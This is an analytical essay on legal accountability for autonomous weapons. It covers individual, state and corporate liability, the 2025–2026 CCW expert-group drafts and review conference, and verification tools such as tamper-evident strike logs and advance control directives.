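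The doctrine works normally when a human subordinate commits a crime with the drone. Heller notes that prosecutors do not have to name the culprit. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the superior's control. If an unknown programmer at a defence contractor sabotaged the drone, the managers with effective control over the programmers could face the same kind of charge, provided they consciously ignored clear warnings.

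### A crime of negligence

Lawmakers could make negligence sufficient for criminal liability, which would directly cover careless commanders and procurers. The American military lawyer Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which officials who buy a weapon would be held responsible for failures that were objectively foreseeable when they reviewed it. Crootof regards this and similar proposals as criminal negligence under another name and opposes them.

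She worries that, because accidents are so common in war, every commander would become a war criminal. Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or choose them for political reasons, and the label would lose its force. She also doubts that lawmakers could confine the rule to autonomous weapons, since it is hard to justify jailing a commander for a careless drone strike but not for an equally careless artillery barrage.

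These are good reasons to keep negligence out of the ICC, which can try only a handful of people. They are weaker reasons to keep it out of national military law. Crootof herself notes that American military law punishes some negligent killings and that the Netherlands and Azerbaijan allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. She also cites a 1921 case in which a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he wrongly passed on what he thought was an order to kill the wounded. None of these countries has ended up treating all its officers as criminals. A court martial could convict the fuel-tank commander of neglecting her duty to read the test report, rather than of a war crime, and the smaller penalty would match what she did.

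Crootof also mentions legal scholar Jens David Ohlin's suggestion to grade war crimes by seriousness. Courts now put an officer who meant to kill civilians in the same category as one who recklessly accepted the risk of killing them. If there were a lesser offence, judges might be more willing to convict people for recklessness.

### Whether existing law is enough

Schmitt's article replies to Human Rights Watch, which had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts. He calls this a false premise, because humans program the weapon, order its use and supervise the people who launch it. Crootof agrees that anyone who acts intentionally or recklessly can be held liable, and calls those the easy cases. They disagree about the importance of the hard case, in which nobody acts intentionally or recklessly but the weapon still does something that would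 be a serious violation.

Heller accepts that nobody is criminally liable in the hard case. He denies that this is an argument against autonomous weapons, since the same is true when a human soldier makes an honest mistake. The argument succeeds only if the weapons produce more unpunishable errors than soldiers do.

Suppose crewed aircraft wrongly kill 40 civilians, 10 of them in crimes that a court could punish and 30 through honest mistakes. Autonomous weapons on the same missions would kill 20, all by mistake. The share of deaths for which a court could convict nobody would rise from 75% to 100%, but the number of such deaths would fall from 30 to 20. Heller would count this as an improvement, and his view is hard to reject because 20 fewer people die overall.

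Bo, replying in the same journal, objects that nobody can make this comparison reliably. Armies lack good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong, and a weapon's accuracy in tests may not hold in new conditions. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. Programmers label the training data, software nominates the target, and an officer approves it, so a wrongful strike may not be attributable to any one of them alone. Bo also objects that Heller treats the existing gap as a fixed feature of war. Officials may use the word "mistake" to hide failures that recur because of how they run targeting.

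Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that every weapon and every soldier has an error rate. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in the kinds of combat where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he would require the state that wants to use it to show this. This requirement partly answers Bo's point about missing statistics, because a state without them could not meet it.

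Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a different objection to Schmitt's position. He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators of the Russian drone chose a category of target and not a particular victim. But choosing a category does not by itself rule out intent. A gunner who shells a barracks can intend to kill the people inside without knowing who they are. An officer who tells a drone to destroy every large cylinder in a town, knowing that many are household water tanks, intends to attack civilian property. The operator does not intend the harm when the drone hits something outside the category, as it did in the invented case. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's stronger point is that a court is unlikely to convict a commander for a death she could not foresee, in a flight nobody could observe.

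Heller has a good answer to the people who want a ban, but it does not show that the law deters well. He acknowledges that their objection is mainly about consequences, because leaving war crimes unpunished makes soldiers more likely to commit them. If deterrence is the aim, the people who most need deterring are those who skip a check or never ask about jamming, and international criminal law holds almost none of them liable. Bo expects this to change as courts ask which risks a person could foresee and whether she failed to supervise the system properly. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software, so no court had applied this approach to one.

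### When the state must pay

A state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, written by the UN's International Law Commission, set out the general rules. They are not a treaty but largely restate customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require, and make full reparation by restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology.

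The Lieber Institute suggests that attribution becomes difficult when a weapon acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, argues instead that a state answers for its armed forces even if a machine carried out the act. Kuwali's view is much more convincing, because a soldier launched the weapon, and a soldier's official acts are the state's acts even if he exceeds his orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I removes most of the remaining doubt by making a party to a war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. It also requires a party that violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions to pay compensation "if the case demands".

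Proving a breach is harder. The 2001 Articles do not require fault, but Mauri, in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), shows that the rules on attacks often do, because they require "constant care" and "feasible" precautions. An attacker who takes both and makes a reasonable mistake has not broken those rules. In 2005 a claims commission decided that Ethiopia was not responsible for some of the damage its aircraft did to civilian sites in Eritrea, because the targeting errors were tragic but not unlawful. In 1999 a NATO pilot fired twice at a railway bridge in Serbia and hit a passenger train both times, and a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor saw no case for a criminal investigation.

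Under these rules, the state therefore owes the families nothing if everyone in the fuel-tank case behaved reasonably. It may still make an *ex gratia* payment, as the United States often does, without admitting wrongdoing.

The state's legal position is worse if the tester hid the bad result. The tester's knowledge and the commander's launch can both be attributed to the state, at least if the tester worked for the ministry, and a state that knew its drones strayed into buildings did not take every feasible precaution. Combining what different people knew and did is an advantage over criminal law, under which one person must have all the knowledge and intent the offence requires.

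### Why families can seldom sue

Even when a state has clearly broken the law, the victims' families may have no court that can hear their claim. Reparation is traditionally a matter between governments, so the victims' own state has to make the claim, and it may prefer to trade it away in a peace settlement. If the families sue the attacking state in their own country, that state can invoke state immunity, the customary rule that one state's courts may not judge another state's sovereign acts.

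In 2012 the International Court of Justice applied this rule to Nazi crimes. Italian courts had allowed victims of forced labour and massacres to claim damages from Germany, and the court held that this violated Germany's immunity, however serious the crimes. Ukraine's Supreme Court refused to follow that approach in 2022, when it decided that Russia could not claim immunity from a Ukrainian family's suit over a death in the war. But a family that wins in a Ukrainian court still has to find Russian assets that a court is willing to seize.

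Suing the attacking state in its own courts avoids the immunity it would have in foreign courts, but often fails for other reasons. Relatives of people killed at Kunduz sued Germany in German courts, and in 2016 the country's highest civil court held that the German law on officials' liability did not cover the army's combat operations abroad. In a case about AI, the Lieber Institute notes, the software's design and training data may also be classified. Victims' families would have to prove a breach without seeing how the system worked.

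### War torts and "killer pays"

Crootof proposes the term "war tort" for a serious violation of international humanitarian law that a state must answer for. In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone, for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. A strike could be both a war crime and a war tort, just as an assault can lead to both a prison sentence and a civil claim. Crootof thinks people now call every violation a war crime, which implies that a violation requires a wicked individual and draws attention away from the state.

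In the fuel-tank case, a war tort would spare the families from having to prove what the commander was thinking, but they would still have to prove a violation. Crootof's 2016 article treats the weapon's harmful action as a violation even if nobody acted wilfully. But if Mauri is right that a reasonable mistake breaches no rule, there is no violation in the very case Crootof designed the war tort for. Crootof addressed this in a 2022 article, which proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts.

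Mauri proposes a strict liability treaty, which he calls "killer pays" after the principle that polluters should pay for pollution. Fault would still matter where the state should have foreseen the malfunction. But the state would have to compensate victims even if nobody was at fault when a weapon hit the wrong target, which Mauri calls a false positive. The treaty would also set strict standards for testing and might create a claims commission to which individuals could apply directly.

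His model is the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. A state is absolutely liable if a satellite it launched falls on someone, but if the satellite hits another country's satellite in orbit, liability depends on fault. The rules differ because both satellite operators chose to do something dangerous and the person on the ground did not. The people in the building resemble the person on the ground. But the convention has seldom mattered in practice. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed and never accepted that it was liable.

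Mauri also considers whether judges could stretch existing law. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had breached its duty to protect life because police had not taken away the gun of a man who then killed ten people at a school. It ruled this way even though the authorities had no reason to know of an immediate threat to the victims. A court could hold armies to a similarly demanding duty of care, but Mauri points out that the United States, Russia, China and Israel do not accept the authority of any such court. He prefers a treaty, but admits that the same countries might not sign one.

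His treaty would also treat similar families differently. Suppose one drone hits the fuel tanks, as intended, and the fire kills a family next door. If the attack was proportionate, their relatives get nothing. If a second drone strays and kills a family across the road, their relatives receive full compensation. Neither family did anything to deserve the risk. Crootof's later proposal avoids this unequal treatment by covering both, but it would cost states much more, so they would be even less willing to accept it.

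Strict liability might also tempt a defender to put civilians at risk. If the attacker has to pay for every stray drone, the defender can make an attack more expensive by parking its fuel tanks beside houses. The Space Liability Convention reduces a payment when the claimant was grossly negligent, but here the defending army, rather than the families claiming compensation, would have created the danger. A treaty could let the attacker recover part of the money from the defender, though both sides would have to trust a commission to decide which of them had endangered the civilians.

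### The companies

The ICC can try only individuals, so it cannot prosecute a company that built a faulty drone. Civil courts can order the company to pay damages. Under product liability law in many countries, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A claimant might argue that a drone's design is defective if it keeps flying blindly after losing its communications link.

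A manufacturer sued over the design of a military system would answer that the army had asked for the feature at issue. American law gives this defence great weight. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued its manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government.

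Under that test, the drone's maker would escape liability if the ministry had specified that the drone should keep flying and had known about the straying. The maker would lose the defence if its engineers had discovered the straying and concealed it. This gives companies a good reason to pass on bad test results, but much less reason to design something safer than the customer ordered.

Defendants can also avoid liability when the harm occurred in combat. In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, and relatives of the dead sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. An appeals court dismissed the claims against both in 1992. The US government has immunity for the combatant activities of its forces in wartime, and the judges reasoned that the companies owed no duty of care to the people those forces fired at.

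Suppliers of general-purpose parts are harder to hold liable. The company that made the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone sold a product that was not defective, and courts do not usually hold a component's maker liable when somebody else turns the component into a weapon. A firm that trained the drone's targeting software would be easier to sue, because the software's error would be a defect in the firm's own product.

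Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the experts' draft for the UN gives technology companies no responsibility, and he wants a treaty that makes them liable. Kuwali would hold designers and manufacturers responsible for defects, negligence and inadequate safeguards. The Lieber Institute suggests dividing liability among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks each took on. The EU has already moved in this direction outside the military. A new directive expressly treats software as a product and lets judges presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and no court has yet applied it to a weapon.

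Even a small share of liability could change how companies design drones. On the earlier figures, a developer who expected to bear just 4% of the losses would pay for a fix that made the drone turn back. A defence ministry could impose that much by contract, requiring the supplier to reimburse part of the compensation whenever an undisclosed fault caused the harm. Suppliers would charge more for their drones, and prices would rise more for unsafe designs than for safe ones.

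Each route serves some of the purposes of accountability better than others.

| Who | What someone must prove | Main obstacle | Which purpose success would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander or operator | Intent and knowledge at the ICC, or recklessness on the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading | Known error rates seldom make the harm nearly certain | Deterrence, moral judgement, and the state's duty to prosecute |
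| Developer or tester | A knowing or deliberate contribution to a war crime | The person who launched the weapon may have committed no crime | Deterrence and moral judgement |
| Superior | A subordinate's crime that the superior knew or should have known about and did not prevent or punish | A drone cannot commit a crime | Deterrence, moral judgement, and the state's duty to control its forces |
| State, under existing law | A breach attributable to the state | Reasonable mistakes breach no rule, and immunity blocks most private suits | Keeping agreements |
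| State, under a "killer pays" treaty | That its weapon hit the wrong target and caused damage | The treaty does not exist | Deterrence, if the cost reaches the people who choose the weapon |
| Manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm | Contractor and combat defences, and secrecy | Deterrence of unsafe design |

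## How agreements on military AI could be made to hold

States keep most of their agreements, even though families can seldom sue a foreign state and no international police force enforces treaties. They do so for several reasons that have little to do with courts.

Reciprocity is one reason states keep agreements on weapons. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it in battle against the other, partly because each expected retaliation in kind. Reciprocity works only if each side knows what the other has done. Soldiers recognise a gas attack, but a strike by an autonomous weapon can look the same as one directed by an operator. Retaliation also tends to fall on people who broke no rule, which is why Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians. Statistical studies of past wars find that armies do respond in kind, though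 more reliably on some matters than on others.

States also protect their reputations, because if a government breaks one promise, others may demand more before they accept its next. Reputation matters less to a state that fears for its survival. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all had good reputations to protect, but in 2025 and 2026 all five left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, though they did so lawfully, by giving notice.

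Neither reason has much force unless somebody monitors compliance, which is why many arms treaties provide for inspections or reports. A treaty can also oblige states to write its rules into their own criminal and military law, so that an individual officer who breaks them can be punished by her own army's courts. A state that breaches a treaty owes reparation, which would make breaches more expensive if the victims had somewhere to claim it.

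### Helping states comply or punishing them

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. They negotiate terms that suit them, and afterwards officials follow the rules because reopening every decision would take too much time. When a state does break a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change how a country works. Sanctions fix none of these problems, and governments seldom impose them because they also hurt the state imposing them. Chayes and Chayes preferred reports, technical help and persistent questioning. Their account fits a small army that has nowhere to test its drones under jamming, because threats would not give it a test range.

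In their 1996 reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but thought this proved little, because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. States have more to gain by cheating on a deep treaty, so enforcing it takes a bigger threat of punishment.

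The arithmetic is the same as for an individual commander. Suppose a state would lose 30 units of value in retaliation, trade and standing if others caught it breaking a promise about autonomous weapons, and the chance of that is 10%. Its expected loss is 3. Training operators costs little, so the state would gain only 1 by breaking a promise to do it, and it keeps that promise. It might gain 10 by breaking a promise to have a human supervise every strike, because its attacks would be faster and it would lose fewer drones to jamming, so it breaks that one. A survey of only the training promise would show excellent compliance. If the chance of getting caught rose to 50%, the expected loss would be 15 and the state would keep both promises.

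Downs and his colleagues are probably right that the promises that matter most have to be backed by threats. An army that is losing drones to jamming gains a great deal by letting them fly without an operator, and friendly questioning will not remove that incentive. But a threat works only if somebody notices the breach, and the way a treaty frames its rules can make breaches easier or harder to notice.

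A study of oil tankers by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) shows that rules hold better when compliance is easy to check. International rules first limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and crews widely ignored the limits. Later rules required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Nearly all owners complied, because inspectors could see the tanks in port, and insurers and the societies that certify ships could insist on them. A rule about the equipment a drone carries is closer to the tank requirement than a rule about how armies use the drone, which is harder to check.

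### What the expert group drafted

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts spent three years on a set of "elements" that a future agreement might contain.

The accountability section of the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 starts from the principle that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, since responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They must also act to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve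 violations.

The draft uses weaker language for the measures that would give an investigator evidence. Under it, states "should" provide understandable controls, instructions and training, carry out legal reviews and realistic testing, and take steps against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The draft leaves any existing legal duties in place.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed the principle about machines but added that accountability means little without meaningful human control over the weapon. That is true of an operator but less true of a procurement officer, who never controls a weapon in flight but can still be held accountable for buying it.

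The group rewrote much of the text before adopting its final report by consensus in early September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last week of talks, records the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explaining his changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was cut from the text and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

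| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By the end of the September 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating incidents | Must | The chair shortened the accountability paragraphs to allow for different national obligations |
| Legal reviews of weapons | Should | Must, to the extent of each state's existing duties |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Shall refrain | The chair deleted it |
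| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | The final report does not mention them |
| Ethical considerations | Should have due regard | The final report does not mention them |
| Traceability | No mention | States added it during 2026 and then removed it |

In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on making and acquiring weapons because of a problem with one verb. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the matter for later negotiations. Austria, Brazil and several others said they regretted the deletion.

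He also said that one of the accountability paragraphs now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He probably meant the paragraph on investigations, since the earlier version specified what states' internal mechanisms had to do. Traceability was still in the text on 3 September. According to another United Nations transcript, Peru welcomed it that day, and Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing. Within two days both terms were gone from the text. Losing traceability matters because an army that cannot trace what its weapon did has little to investigate.

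Even "must" is weaker here than it seems. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey stated that every "must" reflected only obligations a state already had, and that the text created no new ones. It specifically mentioned the paragraph on legal reviews. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires such reviews, so on its own reading that paragraph may require it to do very little.

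The final report weakened the definition less. It keeps the core of the earlier description and adds that the weapon must be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life". In den Bosch explained that this depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone built to destroy fuel tanks therefore counts if it can kill people. It also counts if its user gives it a category of target and lets it choose which to attack, but apparently not if the user chose the particular group of targets it attacks.

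The December draft has almost no enforcement provisions. Each state investigates itself, with no deadline and no outside body to receive the findings. Nobody can demand an inspection or file a complaint. Victims have no right to learn the result, and the draft states no consequence for a state that ignores the rules. The duty to investigate also covers only incidents that may involve violations, so an army that decided at the outset that the fuel-tank strike was an honest mistake could conclude that it had nothing to investigate.

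States have achieved more than this under the same convention before. Its protocol on mines, which they strengthened in 1996, requires them to impose criminal penalties on people who violate it by wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians. It also requires anti-personnel mines to give a metal detector the same response as at least eight grams of iron, which anyone with a detector can check. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted that protocol, which makes it harder to argue that the convention cannot regulate weapon design.

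### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the report, shows that the states were still far from agreement. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States praised the report but wanted more work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. France said the text still fell short on several subjects, including the practical implementation of accountability.

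In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year for two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that a group of seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier.

The conference adopted neither plan. On 21 November, it gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting ends. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russia argued existing law was enough and that its procedural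 objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Reuters also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty. The campaigners counted 98 countries on that side, but some of those were only open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, given that the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

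Some observers now want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, as governments did for the landmine ban of 1997 and the ban on cluster munitions of 2008. Such a treaty could demand a lot of its members, but the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the states with most to gain from the weapons, would probably stay out of it. A treaty negotiated inside the convention could include them, but it would ask only for what the most reluctant party was willing to give. Downs and his colleagues would expect very high compliance with that treaty because it would require so little.

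Whether an agreement is legally binding will still make some difference. A state that broke a binding protocol would owe reparation, and its own courts might apply the protocol's rules. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a state had broken a binding promise to investigate itself. They could learn more from a voluntary framework under which states exchanged test results.

### Promises without a treaty

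States have already made some voluntary promises. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Unlike the CCW talks, the declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who use or approve the systems, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also develop military AI by methods that their own defence personnel can understand and audit.

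That last promise is useful, but an army that audits itself doesn't explain its conduct to anyone outside, and the declaration creates no forum to hear complaints. The declaration probably works best in the way Chayes and Chayes would hope, by giving officers in smaller armies a checklist and someone in an allied ministry to ask about it.

American policy rests mainly on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon can meet this requirement without a human approving each target if a commander judges carefully before launch. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Some systems are exempt from this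 review, such as guns that defend ships and bases against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

A directive can constrain American officers more than a declaration can, because they must obey it and a superior can discipline those who don't. But it gives no rights to foreign governments or to people whom a drone might strike, and the department that wrote it can change it.

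### What inspectors can see

Arms inspectors have dealt with hostile and secretive governments before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side checked. Missiles that had been crushed or burned could not be returned to service. American inspectors then stayed for years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, which still made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one. Because the two missiles differed physically, the inspectors could tell them apart with a large X-ray scanner.

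Chemical inspectors have a harder task, because a plant that makes pesticides may also be able to make ingredients for nerve agents. They compare a factory's records with the quantities on site and take samples. Investigators can also find evidence after an attack. In 2020, a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. It relied partly on samples and fragments from the site. The other states then suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation, a mild penalty for using nerve gas. Good detection does not guarantee enforcement, but Syria would have faced no penalty without it.

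Inspectors can count the missiles that a treaty bans, but they have much less to find when a rule requires human supervision, because it restricts how soldiers use a weapon they may lawfully own. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval on Monday and choose its own targets on Tuesday, after a technician has changed a setting or loaded new software, and it will look the same from the outside. If inspectors visited a depot and found all 100 drones in supervised mode, they would know only what mode the drones were in during the visit.

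Defining weapons by capability solves part of this problem, since a drone with such a switch counts as autonomous in either position. But the draft regulates most autonomous weapons instead of banning them, so outsiders still need to know what happened on a particular flight. Networks make it harder even to identify which equipment to inspect. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari describes sensors, software and launchers that share the work of finding and attacking a target. Their roles may change from one strike to the next, so it may not be possible to tell beforehand which combination will amount to an autonomous weapon.

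Inspectors could ask to read the software, but few armies would agree. An enemy who knew how the drone identified fuel tanks could build decoys or hide real tanks. In its statement, Turkey has already rejected any reading of the final report that would require states to share source code or training data. Even with full access, inspectors would face the problem Matthias raises, that engineers cannot simply read a neural network.

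Wreckage can sometimes show that nobody was supervising a drone when it struck, as when the drone carried no radio link. But the presence of a link doesn't show that an operator was paying attention. To find that out, an investigator needs a record made at the time.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An ordinary log is weak evidence because the army that keeps it can edit it. Engineers can make later edits detectable with a fairly simple method.

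1. The system records each event as it happens, such as a launch, a lost link or an officer's approval of a target.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each new fingerprint also covers the previous one, so the records form a chain.
3. At short intervals the army sends the latest fingerprint to an outside keeper, such as a national auditor or a neutral state. The keeper cannot read the log from it.
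4. After a strike, an investigator recomputes the chain from the army's log. If someone has changed or removed an earlier record, the result no longer matches what the keeper holds.

A match proves, to anyone who trusts the keeper and can read the log, that the log is the same one the army had when it sent the fingerprint. It does not prove that the entries were true, because a drone that mistakes a roof for a tank will record a tank. It also does not reveal flights that nobody logged.

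The method suits decision-support systems, whose records stay on the army's own servers. A log could show that an officer approved 100 targets in a day and spent 20 seconds on each. That would be evidence against both her and the general who set her pace.

The fuel-tank drone is a worse case because whatever it recorded after losing its link was probably destroyed with it. A crash-proof recorder like those on airliners might cost more than a cheap drone. The log at the launch site would still show the commander's orders, when the link failed and which version of the software was on board. Testing that version under jamming would help a court judge what the commander and the developers should have expected, though it would not reconstruct the fatal flight.

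An army also has to be willing to hand the log over. States have accepted a similar duty for mines. The 1996 protocol requires each side to record where it lays them and, once active hostilities end, to give the information to the other side and the UN. Strike logs could stay sealed during a war and go to a claims commission afterwards. Families would wait years, but an army has less reason to keep secret how a drone finds its targets once newer drones have replaced it.

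Guilty officers will deliberately get rid of logs as long as doing so harms them less than producing them. A court or other reviewing body can counter this incentive by presuming that missing records would have shown wrongdoing if the army cannot explain why they are missing. The European Court of Human Rights already reasons similarly about deaths in custody, where the state alone may know what happened.

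### Instructions written before the launch

A log records what happened but may not show what the commander wanted. In 2023, Devitt proposed that commanders set out their decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive". The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later cannot speak for themselves. Similarly, a commander has time to think before an operation but may have none during it.

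Suppose the commander had written that the drone could attack cylinders more than ten metres long, inside a marked area and before four o'clock, and must turn back if its link failed for 30 seconds. The army would have sent a fingerprint of this directive to the keeper before launch, so nobody could rewrite it later. If the link then failed and the drone flew on, it would have departed from her orders, and the developers or the maintenance crew would have to explain why. If she had written that it should continue without the link, she would have to defend that choice. A court martial could use the directive as proof of what she authorised and to help tell her failure from a developer's.

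The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient makes decisions about her own body, while the people in the building have no say in the attack. A directive can record the commander's reasons for exposing them to the risk, but they still have not consented to it. Standard wording is also a danger. If every commander signs the same form permitting attacks on "military objectives in the area of operations", a signature does not prove that the commander considered the risk.

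The UN text could have helped here. Its December draft asked states to limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, which is most of what a good directive would contain. It also asked them to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, since a directive is worth little if the software can change it during a mission. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the final session, urged states to keep both provisions. France later named the limits on changing parameters among the matters that still needed work.

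### Legal reviews of software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at what the weapon does, how accurately, and the conditions in which soldiers will use it. For the fuel-tank drone, they would ask how often it strays when jammed. If they limited its use to open country, a commander who sent it over a town could not claim to have relied on the review.

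A weapons review is better than a trial for catching design faults because it happens before anyone dies. But it mostly provides evidence to the state that carries it out, since Article 36 does not require publication. Many states also have no regular procedure for such reviews. A ministry could publish a short summary of the conditions its reviewers approved without revealing how the software works. Allies that wanted to buy the same drone would have a good reason to ask for that summary.

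Updates cause more trouble. If a drone hits no buildings in 300 jammed test flights, reviewers can be about 95% confident that it will hit one in fewer than 1% of such flights. Once the developers change the targeting software, those flights are much weaker evidence about the new version. An army that updated the software every two weeks and repeated the whole test each time would need 7,800 flights a year. It could reasonably run fewer for small changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes are small, and the developers have a stake in that decision.

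The December draft called for a review of modifications that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets. At the September preparatory meeting, the United States said the group had lacked time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and France listed the subject as unfinished. This is a serious gap, because an army could change its software after a sound review and use the new version without another review. Comparing the fingerprint of the approved version with the one in the launch log would at least show whether the software had changed.

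### Telling the legislature

A legislature controls the money for weapons, and in many countries it can summon ministers and officials to explain themselves. It is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense and can impose real consequences, provided someone keeps it informed.

The US Congress has begun to require this. A 2023 law obliges the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and a 2024 law requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These documents could give the committees a record of what the Pentagon told them and when. If an official claimed that the weapon had never received a waiver, members could check the claim against that record. Misleading Congress can end an official's career even when the strike broke no law.

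Members of Congress can seldom check for themselves whether a notice is true. Much of it may also be secret, so a member who read about an alarming failure rate might be unable to mention it in public. A yearly total of approvals arrives too late to stop a purchase, but a notice of each waiver, with the reasons and the test results, would let a committee object while the drones were still on order.

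Legislators answer to their own voters, not to foreign families whose relatives die in strikes, so a committee may care more about the price of a drone than about whom it killed. But the committee can demand records that those families could never obtain, and it could withhold part of the army's budget for the next year until the army produced the logs of every strike that killed civilians.

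## Whether prosecutions have deterred wartime abuses

In 1993 the UN Security Council created a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia during the war there. Unlike the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals, which tried people after their war had ended, it could charge commanders who were still giving orders, and its founders hoped this would restrain them. Two years later, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. Snyder and Vinjamuri, in *Trials and Errors*, concluded that the tribunals for Yugoslavia and central Africa had "utterly failed to deter subsequent abuses". They thought amnesties and truth commissions had done better, largely because these sought the cooperation of powerful people with a stake in the outcome.

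Srebrenica shows that the tribunal did not deter everyone, but nobody can count any massacres it prevented. Researchers have therefore compared countries, armed groups and periods to see whether fewer people die when the threat of prosecution is greater.

### The International Criminal Court and the killing of civilians

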